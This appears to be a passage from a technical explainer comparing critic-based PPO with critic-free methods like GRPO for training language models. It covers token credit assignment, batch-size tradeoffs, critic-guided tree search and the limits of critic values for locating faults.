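According to *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, developers dropped critics largely because they take a lot of compute to train and often fail when rewards are sparse and reasoning is long. Critic-free methods give every token in a response the same advantage. *R³L* (2026) points out that a mistake in the last step therefore lowers the probability of all the correct reasoning before it. Critic-free methods also need several responses to each prompt, whereas PPO can learn from one.

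### How whole-response rewards can still sort out tokens

Giving every token in a response the same advantage can still work, because a token's correct advantage is based on the final score averaged over all the responses that could follow it. If good and bad answers both recommend a windowsill, training raises the probability of "windowsill" after some answers and lowers it after others, and these changes tend to cancel. If only bad answers say "daily", training lowers the probability of that word each time.

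Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, argue that this already happens within a single batch. If $m_{i,u}$ measures how strongly response $i$ pushes the weights in some direction $u$, the total push in that direction is

$$S_u = \sum_i \hat A_i\, m_{i,u} = \sum_i \hat A_i\,(m_{i,u} - \bar m_u),$$

because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Take the four basil answers with advantages 1, 1, −2 and 0. If each pushes equally on "windowsill", the total is zero. If only the third contains "daily", the total for that word is −2.

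Cheng and colleagues trained models with GRPO on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and measured each token's probability before and after an update. For nearly half the tokens, the probability fell when the response's advantage was positive or rose when it was negative. Much of this came from other occurrences of the same token in the batch, especially where the model had been unsure of the token in both places.

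They also ran rollouts from just before and just after a sample of tokens. In both successful and failed responses, tokens that had become more likely were worth more on average than tokens that had become less likely. This is direct evidence that GRPO assigns some credit to the right tokens. But the difference is small, on the scale of thousandths in some of their plots, and it shrank or reversed when nearly all the responses to a prompt succeeded or nearly all failed.

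To strengthen the cancellation, Cheng and colleagues kept all responses to a prompt in the same update and balanced successes with failures. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary training had collapsed.

Graded preference scores would nearly always put some responses above the group average and some below it, so cancellation should be possible there too, but these experiments don't test it. Cancellation also gives credit to phrases that merely correlate with better answers, such as "Great question" if the better answers happen to open with it. Because the credit exists only in the combined update, GRPO leaves no token scores to inspect.

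### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. They measure how closely a batch's update points in the direction of the correct one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. For a batch of $B$ responses it is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the method's average update and $\nu$ measures its noise. Larger batches reduce the effect of noise but can't lift the similarity above $c$, which the critic's bias holds down.

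Suppose PPO has $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 responses per batch, PPO's similarity is 0.42 and GRPO's is 0.29. With 10,000, PPO's has leveled off at 0.60 and GRPO's is 0.91. The two are equal at about 500 responses per batch.

Their language-model results follow this pattern. On math problems with checked answers, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, while GRPO led or tied every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On command-line tasks graded by hidden tests, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. On these tasks, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, 91 GPU-hours instead of 342.

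PPO kept up at large batches only when it relied lightly on the critic. In simulated control tasks, setting λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, worked about as well as the highest λ below 1 that Wei and colleagues tried. The critic was more useful on longer tasks, which agrees with *Revisiting GRPO in Classical Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2025), where methods without a critic fell behind PPO on all but short tasks.

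A critic will probably perform worse for a developer working with preferences than it did in these runs. The critics in the mathematics runs received the correct answer and a solution as extra input, and those in the command-line runs received the grading tests, but most chat prompts have nothing comparable.

### A critic that made training worse

In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 90.3% on GSM8K's grade-school math problems when trained with group averages, but only 80.7% when trained with a critic. The starting model scored 88.9%, so training with the critic lowered its accuracy.

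The setting is unusual because the model is a block-wise diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens of a 32-token block at once and can mask uncertain ones again. Its reward combined a check of the final answer with a bonus for speed, measured in tokens per pass through the network. The version with the critic was also slightly slower, at 5.14 tokens per pass compared with 5.58.

Hu and colleagues conjecture that the text changes too abruptly between steps for the critic to follow, and that the critic's errors build up along the response and reverse the signs of advantages. But they used λ = 1, so the critic's later errors cancel and only its error at the current step remains. That error can still reverse signs, add noise and interact badly with clipping. Switching from group averages to a critic may also have changed the balance between accuracy and speed. This single comparison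 on one benchmark is a reason to run GRPO or RLOO alongside any new critic, but it is weak evidence about critics for ordinary chat models.

### Steering with the critic

Developers usually throw the critic away after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to choose tokens. Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. Before writing each token, it explores a tree of possible continuations, repeatedly moving from a prefix $s$ to the token with the highest

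$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average of the critic's values beyond that token, $s'$ is the prefix that includes it, $N$ counts visits, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term favors tokens that are likely under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new prefix, the critic scores it, and the score updates the averages along the path to that prefix. After 20 such passes, the method outputs the token with the most visits.

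Liu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with a reward model trained on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| How the next token was chosen | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the PPO policy | 1.72 |
| Search with the critic | 1.75 |
| Search with the reward model in place of the critic | 1.70 |
| By the critic's values, without search | 0.89 |

People also preferred the responses from the search, which had a win rate 5 percentage points higher. That gain is small for a method that, by a simple estimate, could be up to 40 times slower. The gain was much larger with a sentiment classifier as the reward, where the share of 20-token continuations with the desired positive tone rose from 52% to 87%. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering with prefix scores trained on a preference reward worked less well than picking the best of several complete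 replies.

The last row of the table shows how bad the results can be when the critic has more influence. A critic used as a baseline scores whatever text the policy happened to write, but a search selects the text with the highest value, which may be high because the text is good or because the critic is wrong.

Suppose 20 candidate tokens have correct values that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed and independent, the candidate with the highest output looks about 0.95 better than average. Its real advantage is only 0.04, because the expected real share of the apparent gain is

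$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.5^2} \approx 4\%.$$

A perfect critic would have gained 0.19. Most single steps hardly change the expected reward, at least in the mathematics solutions that Kazemnejad and colleagues audited, so the real differences between candidates are often small. Repeating the choice at every token can also produce text unlike anything in the critic's training data, where its errors may be larger. Tree search limits the effect of these errors by averaging several values and favoring tokens that are likely under the policy.

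Even exact values would be slightly wrong for guiding a search, because they are defined for the ordinary policy writing the rest of the response, while the search will keep choosing tokens. Their units can also be wrong. The PPO code for the chat model had rescaled the rewards in every batch by a factor that nobody could recover later, so Liu and colleagues had to leave the drift penalty out of the search. They warn that this raises the risk of exploiting the reward. A developer who plans to steer with the critic should keep the reward scale fixed during training and save it with the penalty settings.

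### Showing the values to a person

A critic can improve training without locating faults. At λ = 1, a better critic helps mainly by reducing noise, and it can do that by predicting the prompt's average reward at every token, which wouldn't show where a response went wrong. The task gains of VinePPO and TPPO, and the good PPO results with a frozen TCRM, therefore don't show that a drop in value marks a bad sentence. At a lower λ the intermediate values do affect the update, but Li and colleagues beat plain PPO even after adding random noise to their token rewards.

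A critic with good average accuracy can also be poor at locating faults, because most sentences are sound. Suppose 5% of sentences are faulty, and the critic flags a sentence when the value drops sharply there, which happens at 70% of the faulty sentences and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 sentences, it flags 35 faulty and 95 sound ones, so about three flags in four are false alarms. The same critic would still rank a faulty sentence below a sound one most of the time.

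Such flags can help an editor decide where to look first. A developer should confirm the drop in value with rollouts before presenting a flag as an explanation of a low score, and should confirm it with human comparisons of finished responses before calling the flagged sentence a fault.
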